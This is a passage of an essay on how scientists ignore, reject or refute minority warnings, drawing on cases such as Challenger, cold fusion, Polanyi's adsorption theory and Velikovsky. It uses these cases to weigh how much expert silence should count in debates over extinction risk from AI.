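# Scientific warnings that were ignored rather than refuted, and what they imply for AI risk

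## What it means to ignore, reject or refute a warning

Scientists test one another's claims by repeating experiments, checking calculations and publishing objections, and in time the field settles on a view. Many claims never get this scrutiny, usually because nobody thinks them worth the trouble, and a few of those later prove correct. Neglect matters most when the claim is frightening, such as a warning that a drug, a machine or a technology will kill people. If the specialists who could check the argument publish nothing about it, everyone else has to decide whether their silence is evidence against the claim, evidence for it, or neither.

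The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues that laypeople lose their grounds for trusting experts unless the experts visibly answer objections, including bad ones, since a layperson cannot tell the bad from the good. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that a layperson who cannot recognise a good objection cannot recognise a good answer either, so a public reply would not restore the trust. He thinks laypeople may instead reason that "if that were a good objection, it would have been appropriately addressed by now", but only on matters prominent enough that a change of expert opinion would make the news. The reasoning also assumes that experts keep up with objections, and a warning about something new may reach a field that has never formed an opinion on it.

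Some people now cite past warnings in the dispute over artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI more capable than people would probably wipe out humanity, write that history is full of "examples of catastrophic risk being minimized and ignored", in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. The public, at least, no longer ignores the subject. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that one AI researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views, though that attention doesn't show whether specialists have answered the argument.

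### What experts can do with a claim

Experts *ignore* a claim when they publish no reply to its argument or evidence. People often call a scientist "ignored" when colleagues only disagreed with him. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group believed it had made new heavy elements, and the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that it might have split the atomic nucleus instead. *Scientific Dissent*, Hook's essay on the fate of minority claims, lists her suggestion as correct but ignored.

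Experts *reject* a claim when they give reasons for turning it down but don't show that it is false. Many geologists did this to Alfred Wegener's proposal that the continents move. The physicist James Trefil writes in a column for the American Physical Society that Wegener's book was "hardly ignored". Experts *refute* a claim when they show it to be false with a test, calculation or argument that the field accepts. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) recalls a 2011 report that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, which turned out to be due to a loose optical lead. A field *vindicates* a claim when it later accepts the claim because of evidence, as doctors did with Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's finding that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers.

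A claim can move between these states, sometimes very fast. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, a supplier for the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the boosters' elastic seals might fail in cold weather, and argued against launching *Challenger* the next day. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts that Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one of them asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. The engineers had argued for hours, so their superiors had rejected the warning rather than ignored it, and the accident vindicated it.

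Different experts may also treat the same claim differently. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his collaborators reported that DNA extracts could transform bacteria, which was the first good evidence that genes are made of DNA rather than protein. By Hook's account, other microbiologists quickly repeated the work. Protein chemists objected that the extract might have contained a little protein. Most geneticists, who worked on higher organisms, could not judge that objection and had little use for the finding, so they ignored it. Anyone who complains that "science" ignored a claim therefore has to say which scientists ignored it and whether they were able to assess it.

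A warning can be famous and still be ignored. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and suggested that such talk serves the interests of technology firms. Price objects that the editors cannot have had the expertise to dismiss the concern with such certainty. The editorial also leaves the argument for the danger unanswered, since it is about whether the subject deserves attention and who gains from it.

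### Warnings and discovery claims

A minority warning is a claim, made by one or a few people against the accepted view, that something causes or will cause serious harm. A discovery claim is a claim that something new exists or happens, with no prediction of harm. Lists of vindicated outsiders usually mix the two. *Zangger's Law* and Famous Scientists' *7 scientists whose ideas were rejected during their lifetimes* both include Ignaz Semmelweis, the Hungarian doctor who pressed his colleagues to wash their hands, and Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift. Semmelweis gave a warning, because he said that doctors were causing the deaths of women in maternity wards. Continental drift threatened nobody, so Wegener's was a discovery claim. So was cold fusion, which Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in 1989 and which promised abundant energy. Both still come up often in discussions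 of how experts treat warnings.

The distinction is relevant to the harm a slow response can do. Mainstream geologists resisted Wegener's theory of continental drift for about four decades, and the delay mainly harmed geology. When experts resist a true warning, people keep getting hurt in the meantime. Price and his colleagues at Cambridge made this point when they sought funding to study extreme technological risks. They wrote that normal science eventually sorts good fringe ideas from bad ones, but that with such risks the wait itself "might be extremely costly".

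Warnings are also harder to check. A chemist who doubts a new reaction can try it, but there may be no way to test a warning about a rare or unprecedented disaster short of the disaster itself. The people who give such a warning have to rely on scarce data and a good deal of speculation. Warnings meet a different kind of resistance too, because heeding them takes somebody's money or time. The NASA manager who did not want to wait until April, for example, had a schedule to keep.

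Price would not draw so firm a line between neglected dangers and neglected opportunities. He notes that hungry sailors who miss an island may die as surely as sailors who hit an iceberg, and he uses cold fusion as a stand-in for neglected risks because wrongly dropping a clean source of energy could also do great harm. He is right that delay can be harmful in both cases; patients with ulcers presumably waited longer than necessary for good treatment. But the comparison is only partly apt, because Fleischmann and Pons got the world's attention at once and many laboratories tried their experiment. What happened to cold fusion later may teach something about how a field treats a discredited topic, but not about how experts respond to a danger that nobody has examined.

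### Silence as evidence

Logicians traditionally call it a fallacy to infer that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that this is too harsh because some such inferences are legitimate and the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. How strongly a lack of proof or disproof supports a conclusion depends on how strongly it is connected with the truth of the claim.

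Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, express the connection with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(H | e) / P(not-H | e) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | not-H)]

Here H is the claim and e is the evidence, which in this case is that no expert has replied. The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the claim is true once one knows that no expert has replied. The first term on the right is the prior odds, the odds before one knows this. The last term is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so a ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

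Young and colleagues give an example of each. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Nobody would have evidence against the teapot whether it existed or not, so the lack of such evidence doesn't bear on whether it exists. In the second example, someone accuses a partner of an affair and gets no answer. An innocent partner would probably have denied it, so the silence is some evidence of guilt. It also matters whether the silent person knows the answer. In an experiment by the same researchers, 325 British participants read about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was the finance minister than when it was a junior member with no role in finance, who might not have known.

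As an invented example of the rule applied to warnings, suppose that 2 in every 100 frightening claims of some kind are true, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. Suppose also that experts leave 80 percent of the false claims unanswered, because they see no point in replying, but only 40 percent of the true ones, because someone tends to notice a sound argument. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. The odds for an unanswered claim fall to 1 to 98, so the probability that it is true falls from 2 percent to about 1 percent.

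The result would reverse if experts enjoyed refuting bad arguments and went quiet mainly when they could not find the flaw. Suppose they leave 20 percent of false claims and 60 percent of true ones unanswered. The ratio becomes 3, the odds rise to 3 to 49, and the probability is a little under 6 percent. There is some reason to think experts sometimes behave this way. In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander observes that creationists and opponents of vaccines meet furious opposition, while the dissenters he finds most sensible meet something closer to boredom. But he adds that astronomers are also bored by obvious cranks, which he says makes the pattern a poor guide.

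Even in the more favourable version, an unanswered claim is still very probably false. For it to have an even chance of being true, experts would have to be 49 times as likely to stay silent about a true claim as about a false one. The result in this example depends mostly on the figure of 2 percent, so it matters a great deal where such a figure comes from.

### Base rates and remembered cases

The base rate for a kind of claim is the share of such claims that prove true, and it supplies the prior odds for a new claim of that kind. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had designed the part they were worried about, so their warning had higher prior odds than a letter from a stranger claiming to have disproved relativity. Much of the disagreement about neglected warnings is over whether to compare them with all fringe ideas or only with serious warnings from qualified people.

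Popular history is a bad place to look for the share of neglected claims that turn out to be true, because writers retell the stories of outsiders who were right and have little reason to retell the others. If the rate is again 2 percent, 20 of every 1,000 neglected claims are true. If writers cover 15 of those and only 5 of the 980 false ones, three in four of the neglected claims their readers encounter will be correct. Quartz, introducing a list of 20 once-rejected ideas, concedes that rejected ideas turn out to be wrong far more often than right, and so does Price, who has more sympathy than most for outsiders. Skeptics call the mistake of ignoring this the "Galileo gambit". Orac (2017), in *The Galileo Gambit*, complains that promoters of quack medicine like to cite Galileo or Semmelweis as though rejection by the establishment were itself a recommendation.

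Selection can also hide true warnings. When officials heed a warning in time, the disaster does not happen, and the warning may get little attention afterward. Other true claims may still be unread. These gaps don't make the popular lists more reliable, but they do make the real base rate hard to measure, since a claim that nobody answered leaves little trace in the journals.

Even a well-founded probability is not enough to decide what to do. Dismissing a true claim is a false negative, and accepting a false one is a false positive. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, compares a hospital emergency room with a criminal court. The emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be well, to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. The court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Even when they face the same uncertainty, they set different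 thresholds because their errors have different consequences. A 1 percent chance that a warning is true might be ample reason to investigate it, even though the warning is almost certainly wrong. A larger feared disaster lowers the probability at which a response makes sense, but it does not make the warning more likely to be true.

False positives, in which officials heed a dissenting scientist who is wrong, can also kill people. Peter Duesberg, a respected cancer researcher, maintained that HIV does not cause AIDS, though nearly all his colleagues disagreed. Hook writes that the South African government followed Duesberg's advice and withheld effective treatment and prevention, causing more than 300,000 avoidable deaths.

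### Three readings of an unanswered warning

Price argues for taking an unanswered warning seriously, because experts may avoid a subject to protect their reputations and not because they have found anything wrong with it. Price adds that missing a true warning would do enough harm that even an unlikely one deserves a look. Levy and Hook think there are reasons to trust mainstream scientists when they ignore a claim, because good claims generally do get attention and scientists who stopped to answer every bad one would get nothing else done. Hook draws here on the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who thought scientists were right to ignore a claim that no simple chain of reasoning connects to accepted knowledge. Stent's 1972 proposal is the starting point of *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, which Hook edited. Slate Star Codex sketches a third view, that the meaning of experts' silence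 depends on whether they have examined the warning and rejected it or have never examined it.

They disagree partly about historical facts, such as whether experts ignored the famous outsiders or argued with them and lost, and how often neglected claims prove right. The hardest disagreement is over whether any sign visible before the outcome was known would have distinguished someone like Semmelweis from a crank.

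## The case for taking an unanswered warning seriously

If experts avoid a subject to protect their careers, as Price suspects, they will avoid it whether or not the warning is true, so their silence is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). But a warning that was unlikely to be true to begin with is still unlikely, so Price also needs a reason for people to look into warnings that are probably false, which he takes from Heather Douglas.

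### The reputation trap

Price described the "reputation trap" in a 2015 essay on cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse at roughly room temperature. In his account, the trap begins when scientists reject a claim early and in public, as they did with Fleischmann and Pons in 1989 after many laboratories failed to reproduce the heat the two chemists had reported. The topic then gets a bad name, which damages the reputation of anyone who looks at it again. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory that later reopened the subject, said that others who had tried it over the years thought it "a career ender". Scientists therefore stay away and don't read new evidence, and journals are reluctant to review it. Outsiders see that no respected scientist takes an interest and conclude that the first dismissal was right.

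Price calls the reasoning circular. Physicists say they ignore new positive results because cold fusion is pseudoscience, a view they base on the failed experiments of 1989. But a sound new result would be a reason to doubt the 1989 verdict, so that verdict can't justify leaving the result unread. Conclusions drawn from a failure to reproduce an experiment are always provisional, and the physicists Price asked thought cold fusion very unlikely but did not claim that theory rules it out.

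A physicist with limited time may reasonably use an old verdict to decide what to read, just as he uses a journal's reputation. But he is wrong to count the later lack of good evidence as further support for the verdict, because he and his colleagues have not been looking for any. One of Price's own examples shows why editors take the same shortcut. Two Swedish physicists told an interviewer that a plasma physics journal had declined to send their 2015 paper to reviewers. The paper proposed a mechanism for a reactor built by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi. Price later conceded that Rossi had not proved his claims and that there was evidence of dishonesty in his business dealings.

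Isolation can also make the evidence worse. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes a 1994 essay by David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute. Goodstein wrote that the remaining cold fusion researchers felt under siege and seldom criticised one another, for fear of helping their critics, and that "crackpots flourish" in such conditions. An outsider who reads their papers will therefore find weaker work than the field might have produced if mainstream scientists had kept arguing with it, and will have trouble telling whether it is weak because there is no effect to find or because nobody competent was checking.

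Price accepts that reputation has a place in science. He follows the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists need some protection from constant challenges to their basic assumptions to get ordinary work done. His complaint is about cases in which a wrong dismissal would have serious consequences. He also worries that scientists can't easily discuss whether their standards are too strict, because anyone who raises the question on behalf of a discredited topic looks like a crank.

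### Josephson's talk

Brian Josephson, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for work on superconductors, made a broader complaint in a 2004 talk, whose abstract is on the website of the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. He intended it as a counterpart to a well-known lecture by the chemist Irving Langmuir on "pathological science", in which researchers fool themselves into seeing effects that don't exist. Josephson described the opposite error, in which scientists reject phenomena that are "almost certainly real" for reasons as bad as those that misled Langmuir's subjects. His main examples were continental drift and cold fusion.

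Some of his points are good. When two laboratories get different results, the one that found no effect may be the more careful, but it may also have failed to create the right conditions. He also disliked the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, because a critic can keep raising the standard as the evidence comes in. Price accepts the maxim as a reason for caution, but says it doesn't excuse refusing to look at the evidence.

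The talk is less useful as a guide to which claims deserve better treatment. Calling a rejected phenomenon "almost certainly real" assumes the answer. Josephson illustrated the scorn he objected to with a newspaper story about a row over telepathy, so he apparently wanted the same protection for telepathy as for continental drift. The US Department of Energy had just agreed to review cold fusion research, and he predicted that reviewers who looked at the work would "almost inevitably" conclude that fusion can happen at ordinary temperatures. According to Price, a third of the 18 reviewers found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing, and only one found it completely convincing. That is more support than most physicists would have guessed, but much less than Josephson expected.

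### Inductive risk

Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Douglas argues that how much evidence people demand should depend on how bad each error would be. Invented numbers can illustrate two of her examples, an emergency room and a criminal court. If doctors think sending home a patient with a heart attack is 100 times as bad as admitting a healthy one, they will do the least harm on average by admitting anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. If a court thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, it should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent.

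The doctor can estimate from the evidence how likely a heart attack is, but the evidence can't establish that the threshold should be 1 percent. In a passage that Price quotes, Douglas rejects shielding scientists from having to think about the consequences of their errors, as we might do by leaving the choice of threshold to officials and letting scientists report probabilities. We blame reckless drivers for ignoring what might happen, and she thinks scientists should meet the same standard as everybody else.

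Messinger and colleagues apply this to an earlier Department of Energy panel, which reported in 1989 that the experiments did not provide convincing evidence of a useful source of energy. They compare the panel to a court that convicts a defendant because he has not proved his innocence. Since the world might have lost a clean source of energy, they think the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that nothing of interest was going on. They acknowledge that they are not neutral, since Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team that the department funds to study the subject. The panel was less negligent than the comparison implies. It opposed special funding and new research centres but favoured "modest support" for carefully focused experiments, roughly what someone who took the risk of a wrong dismissal seriously might have advised.

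Messinger and colleagues acknowledge that accepting a false claim also does harm. If governments had built research programmes around cold fusion and found nothing, the funders and science generally would have been publicly embarrassed. *Nature* had particular reason to be careful, since critics had attacked it the year before for publishing a paper that seemed to support homeopathy. But this harm falls mostly on editors and officials, while wrongly dismissing a discovery or danger harms everyone else. So the people who decide what gets a hearing probably have some incentive to be too strict.

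### "Big bang, low bar"

Price turns Douglas's argument into a slogan, "Big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price wanted something as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation", so that journalists and scientists would have no excuse for forgetting it.

An invented example shows how the principle works. A chemist warns that a new industrial process could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and her colleagues put the chance that she is right at 1 in 10,000. An inquiry would cost $2 million. It might overlook the fault or finish too late, so suppose that if she is right it has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing the disaster. The expected saving is then

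$1 trillion × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = $10 million,

or five times the cost of the inquiry. The inquiry is worth its cost so long as the chance that she is right is above 1 in 50,000. If the disaster were a thousand times as costly, the threshold would drop to 1 in 50 million.

The same numbers would not justify banning the process. Suppose a ban would certainly prevent the disaster but cost $1 billion. Its expected saving is $1 trillion × 1/10,000, or $100 million, a tenth of its cost. The chemist's colleagues can consistently think that she is almost certainly wrong, that someone should check, and that the factory should stay open in the meantime.

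Another argument for a low bar is that experts can be wrong about how unlikely something is. *Existential Risk*, drawing on work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, points out that when scientists calculate a tiny probability of disaster, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the calculation is mistaken. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and in those cases the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. This supports the view that experts dismiss dangers too confidently, though it is less useful for a warning when nobody has calculated the risk.

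### The Cambridge centre as a counterweight

Price tried to act on these ideas. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), he recalls sharing a taxi in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as of cancer or heart disease. Price had not seen a strong case for quite so much pessimism, but he saw no good grounds for confidence that people would safely survive the arrival of machines more intelligent than themselves, and he thought that was reason enough for concern. He introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and in 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

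When Price and Rees were planning the centre, Price remarked that some of the risks they hoped to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important. They decided the centre should be a "reputational counterweight", using the good names of Cambridge and the centre's supporters to make neglected risks respectable enough to study. They were open about this aim. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price said any serious risks would be more dangerous if "sociological reasons" kept researchers from investigating them. Cook's *Universal bereavement, an inspiring achievement* quotes him telling the Associated Press that the aim was to push the concern "forward in the respectable scientific community". A later workshop brought in researchers who felt their reputations had suffered because they worked on subjects such as geoengineering,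 AI risk and cold fusion.

The founders also wanted the centre to find out which neglected risks "could safely be left on the sidelines". This is harder, because a famous university can make almost any subject more respectable, whether or not the subject deserves it. The University of Cambridge's case study for Britain's 2021 assessment of university research is subtitled "Building a Field and Influencing Policy". That is some evidence that the centre countered the neglect of these risks, but little evidence about whether it chose the right ones.

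### Countless alarms

Most people who object to the low bar worry about what it would let in. Price asks whether scientists could avoid reputation traps "without opening the floodgates", and says he isn't sure. The chemist's warning deserved an inquiry if its probability was 1 in 10,000 but not if it was 1 in a million, and nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a new kind of danger. Suppose officials inquire into 10,000 such warnings, at a total cost of $20 billion. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, the expected saving is $100 billion. If the chance is really 1 in a million, the expected saving is $1 billion and the officials have wasted most of the money. Someone who wants attention can also lower the probability needed to justify an inquiry by describing a larger catastrophe.

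Price's thresholds for taking a possibility seriously differ widely. For cold fusion he suggested 5 percent, which he considered generous to his critics, since hardly anyone would ignore a 1 in 20 chance of clean energy. The critics mostly accepted the principle but replied that the probability was far below 5 percent. For AI that might threaten the species, he takes the safety of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Few alarms would meet a 5 percent threshold, but almost all would meet one of 1 in 10 million.

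He does suggest filtering warnings by expertise. Scientists, he writes, should watch colleagues who are "closer to the action", as herd animals do. This would remove most of the alarms, because most come from people with no special knowledge. The filter works less well for a topic already in the trap, where the people closest to the action are largely those who believed in it strongly enough to stay. Price bet on a cold fusion device and lost, though he reports that the three physicists who judged the bet were more willing than some of his opponents to say that the field deserved attention.

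### Looking and acting

The floodgates objection can be answered by setting the bar for investigating a warning separately from the bar for acting on it. That distinction holds in the chemist's case, where the inquiry was justified and the ban wasn't. Investigation can also be done in stages. A specialist can read an argument in an afternoon and discard most of the bad ones, so only those that remain need laboratory work. Price suggested a prize for the first reliable reproduction of the cold fusion results, which would cost its sponsors very little unless someone won it. A prize for a warning is harder to design, since nobody should have to demonstrate the disaster to win, but sponsors could still reward whoever finds the flaw in the argument.

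Investigating a claim seriously is expensive. Google spent about $10 million on cold fusion and funded some 30 researchers, who found no evidence of the effect, although they learned useful things about metals loaded with hydrogen. That was a small sum for Google, but a government could not do the same for every claim with a few qualified defenders.

Looking into a warning is also closer to acting on it than the reply implies. The Cambridge founders expected serious attention from a famous institution to change how people regarded a subject, and it does. In 2020 the European Union gave about €4 million to a project to study palladium loaded with deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. The project's official description cites Google's experiments, along with their failure to find anything. An expert who looks into a baseless alarm may likewise persuade the public that there is something in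 it.

It is also hard to know when to stop searching. Suppose a claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true and the bar is 1 in 50,000. If a search that would detect a real effect nine times out of ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, still well above the bar. A second, equally good independent search that also found nothing would reduce it to about 1 in 100,000, and the searching could stop. But the claim's defenders can always say that the searchers did not create the right conditions and that a nine-in-ten detection rate was far too optimistic. Messinger and colleagues say much the same about Google's experiments, because the original researchers never published enough detail for anyone to copy their work exactly. If that is right, the $10 million bought only a small change in the odds, and the case for looking again is nearly as strong as before.

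## The case for trusting the mainstream's neglect

Michael Polanyi, a scientist who became a philosopher, argued in a 1963 essay that his field had been entitled to set aside his theory of adsorption, even though it turned out to be largely right. Adsorption is the process by which gas molecules collect on a solid surface, as they do on the charcoal in a gas mask. Polanyi worked out the theory as a young scientist in Hungary, around the start of the First World War. Leading scientists dismissed it, and chemists then neglected it for decades.

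### Polanyi's adsorption theory

Polanyi supposed that a solid surface attracts gas molecules from a distance, much as the Earth's gravity holds the atmosphere. The gas gets denser toward the surface and may condense there into a liquid film many molecules thick. The adsorption potential at a given point is the work that the attraction does in drawing gas to that point from far away. At the outer edge of the film, where the gas is only just dense enough to liquefy, the potential is

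ε = RT ln(P₀/P)

Here P is the pressure of the surrounding gas, P₀ is the pressure at which the gas would liquefy at that temperature, T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. Polanyi assumed that the potential at a given distance from the surface is the same at every temperature, so a chemist could measure how much gas a surface holds at one temperature and predict the amount at another. If a film of a certain volume forms at 300 kelvin when the gas is at 1/100 of its liquefying pressure, a film of the same volume should form at 350 kelvin when the gas is at about 1/52 of its liquefying pressure at that temperature.

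The American chemist Irving Langmuir had a rival theory in which gas molecules stick to the surface in a single layer. Polanyi had not heard of it when he worked out his own. After emigrating to Germany, he defended his theory before Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber, who ran a leading chemistry institute in Berlin, but failed to persuade them. Physicists thought only electrical forces could hold atoms together, and they saw no way for such forces to reach past the first layer of neutral molecules. So the field ignored Polanyi's theory only after critics had given reasons for rejecting it.

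In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show that neutral molecules attract one another and that a molecule in between does not block the pull. That removed the main objection to Polanyi's theory, but chemists took roughly two more decades to return to it. They now use both accounts, Polanyi's mostly for porous materials such as activated carbon and Langmuir's for single layers.

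Polanyi thought his critics could not have avoided the mistake without doing more harm. He argued that scientists need a shared view of how nature works, and have to presume that evidence against it is mistaken, even when they can't say what is wrong with it. They will sometimes be wrong, as they were about him, and he thought science had to accept that.

### Filtering by plausibility

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, had already made the general argument. He compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next step that somebody else's piece makes possible. They need no director, but they must be able to rely on the pieces already in place. Journals attract a constant supply of papers from "cranks, frauds and bunglers", and editors who tested every one would have no time for anything else, so they first ask whether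 a paper is plausible given current knowledge. Polanyi admits that editors will often refuse a paper merely because its conclusions look unsound, and that few laboratories of his day would have accepted a student who wanted to study extrasensory perception.

Eminent scientists have to pass the same filter. In June 1947 Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments which seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could give it up to a hundred electron volts of energy each. Two hydrogen atoms release only about 4.5 electron volts when they join into a molecule. Polanyi thought the result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating.

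Polanyi says the physicists apparently "missed nothing" by ignoring the experiments, since he had found a possible explanation himself. Their silence was neither rejection nor refutation, yet it seems to have been right. But Polanyi could say so only because he had looked into the experiments. The physicists who ignored them had no way of knowing whether the filter had failed in this case.

Polanyi explains how scientists can share a judgment about a claim when none of them understands more than a small part of science. Each scientist can judge work in the areas next to his own, and his neighbours can judge the areas next to theirs, so chains of overlapping competence connect astronomy to medicine. This is a reason to trust the mainstream's neglect, because the judgment doesn't depend on any one person's prejudice. But most people who share the judgment hold it second hand, as Polanyi acknowledges.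 If the few specialists next to a claim have misjudged it, the thousands who agree with them add no further evidence.

### What a reply costs

A person can make a bad claim in an evening, but anyone answering it properly has to reconstruct the argument, find the error, perhaps repeat an experiment, and then explain the error to readers who don't know the subject. Journal editors prefer new findings, and hiring committees give little credit for showing that something nobody believed is false. Whoever made the claim may then change a detail and ask for another reply. Most scientists therefore don't respond to weak work, or to a good deal of respectable work, since formal replies are rare in any field.

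Suppose a field has 100 specialists, each with ten months a year for research, and receives 500 unorthodox claims a year. If a careful reply takes a month, answering them all would take half the field's research time. If 2 percent of the claims are true, the specialists would find ten true ones, spending 50 months of work for each.

Now suppose they spend an hour skimming each claim, about three months in all, and examine only those that look plausible. If four of the ten true claims and ten of the 490 false ones pass, examining those 14 takes another 14 months. The field then finds four true claims in 17 months, or a little over four months each. A funder would prefer the second arrangement, even though it misses six of the ten true claims.

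Six of the 486 unanswered claims are true, so the specialists' silence lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 2 percent to about 1.2 percent. Someone who trusts the mainstream will be right about nearly every unanswered claim, but mainly because true claims were rare to begin with. The silence is weak evidence because it reflects only an hour's skimming. If the initial probability were 30 percent, as it might be for warnings from engineers about their own machine, one in five unanswered claims would be true.

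### Velikovsky

Scientists who do reply may make matters worse. In 1950 the psychoanalyst Immanuel Velikovsky published *Worlds in Collision*, in which he argued from ancient myths that a comet had passed close to the Earth in historical times before becoming the planet Venus. According to Linda Hall Library, astronomers did not object to his comparative mythology but considered the physics impossible. They were also appalled that the publisher was Macmillan, the country's foremost publisher of science books. Gordin (2014) recounts in *Orthodoxy on the Fringe* that influential astronomers and physicists threatened to boycott Macmillan, which passed the book to a competitor, Doubleday, two months after publication.

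Physics Today ran a sarcastic piece congratulating Velikovsky on showing how wrong the astronomers, physicists and mathematicians all were. The physicist Edward Thorndike, one of the first to review his book, wrote that "the physics are not good". According to the American Institute of Physics, the scientists' response made Velikovsky a celebrity and increased his sales.

Polanyi's *The growth of science in society* (1967) used the Velikovsky affair as an example of scientists rejecting a theory as implausible without testing it, which Polanyi thought they were entitled to do. The later history supports him on the science. Velikovsky's followers claimed that space exploration had confirmed his predictions, and *Velikovsky*, a 1980 article in The Christian Science Monitor, examined some of these claims. Velikovsky had predicted moonquakes strong enough for astronauts to feel, but the moonquakes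 that instruments detected were rare and too weak for anyone to notice. He had also predicted that Venus would be hot, which it is, but he did not say how hot.

The affair is less encouraging about how to deal with the public. By 1960, Gordin writes, the scientific establishment was ignoring Velikovsky, but that did not end his popularity either. Steven Shapin writes in the London Review of Books that he returned in the late 1960s with a band of disciples and lectured to large, enraptured audiences on university campuses. His followers later founded their own journals and courses. In 1974, more than 20 years after he became famous, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him a public debate.

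The threatened boycott also went beyond neglect. Polanyi's argument justifies leaving a book unread because a scientist's time is limited, but getting a publisher to drop one takes effort. Polanyi did think scientists needed the public's respect, and he described without complaint how they "pounce" on popular writing that contradicts scientific opinion. By that standard the campaign against Velikovsky failed, because it let him present himself as persecuted.

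Shapin adds that philosophers who were sure Velikovsky was absurd had trouble stating a general standard that would show it. Polanyi would have expected this, because he thought scientists judge plausibility with a trained sense that no rule captures. He may well be right, but then an outsider cannot tell a trained sense from a shared prejudice.

### The stock story of the ignored genius

Velikovsky's admirers could draw on a familiar story in which the scientific establishment ignores an isolated genius and everyone admits after his death that he was right. Trefil says people who tell scientists this story usually want a better hearing for their own theories about ESP or UFOs. They usually cite Galileo or Alfred Wegener, but he says neither fits the story. The Church persecuted Galileo, but European scientists had been debating the Sun-centred system for a century before his popular books.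 They also had good reason to doubt his arguments, since most of his *Dialogue* relied on a completely mistaken theory of the tides.

Trefil points out that Wegener directed a major German research institution and that his critics answered him in detail. Once geologists had enough data from the ocean floor, they changed their minds in less than five years. Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost* (2015) gives a harsher account, in which geologists ostracised Wegener and he lost several teaching appointments over his theory. Both accounts could be partly true, since he was prominent among meteorologists and unwelcome among geologists. The two articles agree that people who challenge a scientific consensus are usually wrong. Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* reaches a similar conclusion, with a rough guess that at most 3.6 percent of major paradigms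 since 1900 were errors that experts stubbornly defended.

Trefil's essay rebuts the usual examples of ignored geniuses but doesn't show that scientists treat obscure claims fairly. Galileo and Wegener wrote books that everyone in their fields knew about, and a genius whom scientists really had ignored would not be well known enough to become a usual example. Trefil also says that scientists reject ESP because there isn't enough data, not because they are closed-minded. Polanyi, who was on the same side, admitted that few laboratories would let a student collect such data. ESP researchers have still had decades to find a convincing effect, so Trefil is probably right about ESP. His reasoning would be much weaker for a subject that nobody had studied.

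### Ulcers and bacteria

The discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers is a better test, because people often tell it as a story of neglect and it is recent enough to date closely. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach tissue samples. Doctors at the time blamed ulcers mainly on acid and generally believed bacteria could not live in the stomach. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined Warren in 1981, and the next year they grew the organism, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the laboratory.

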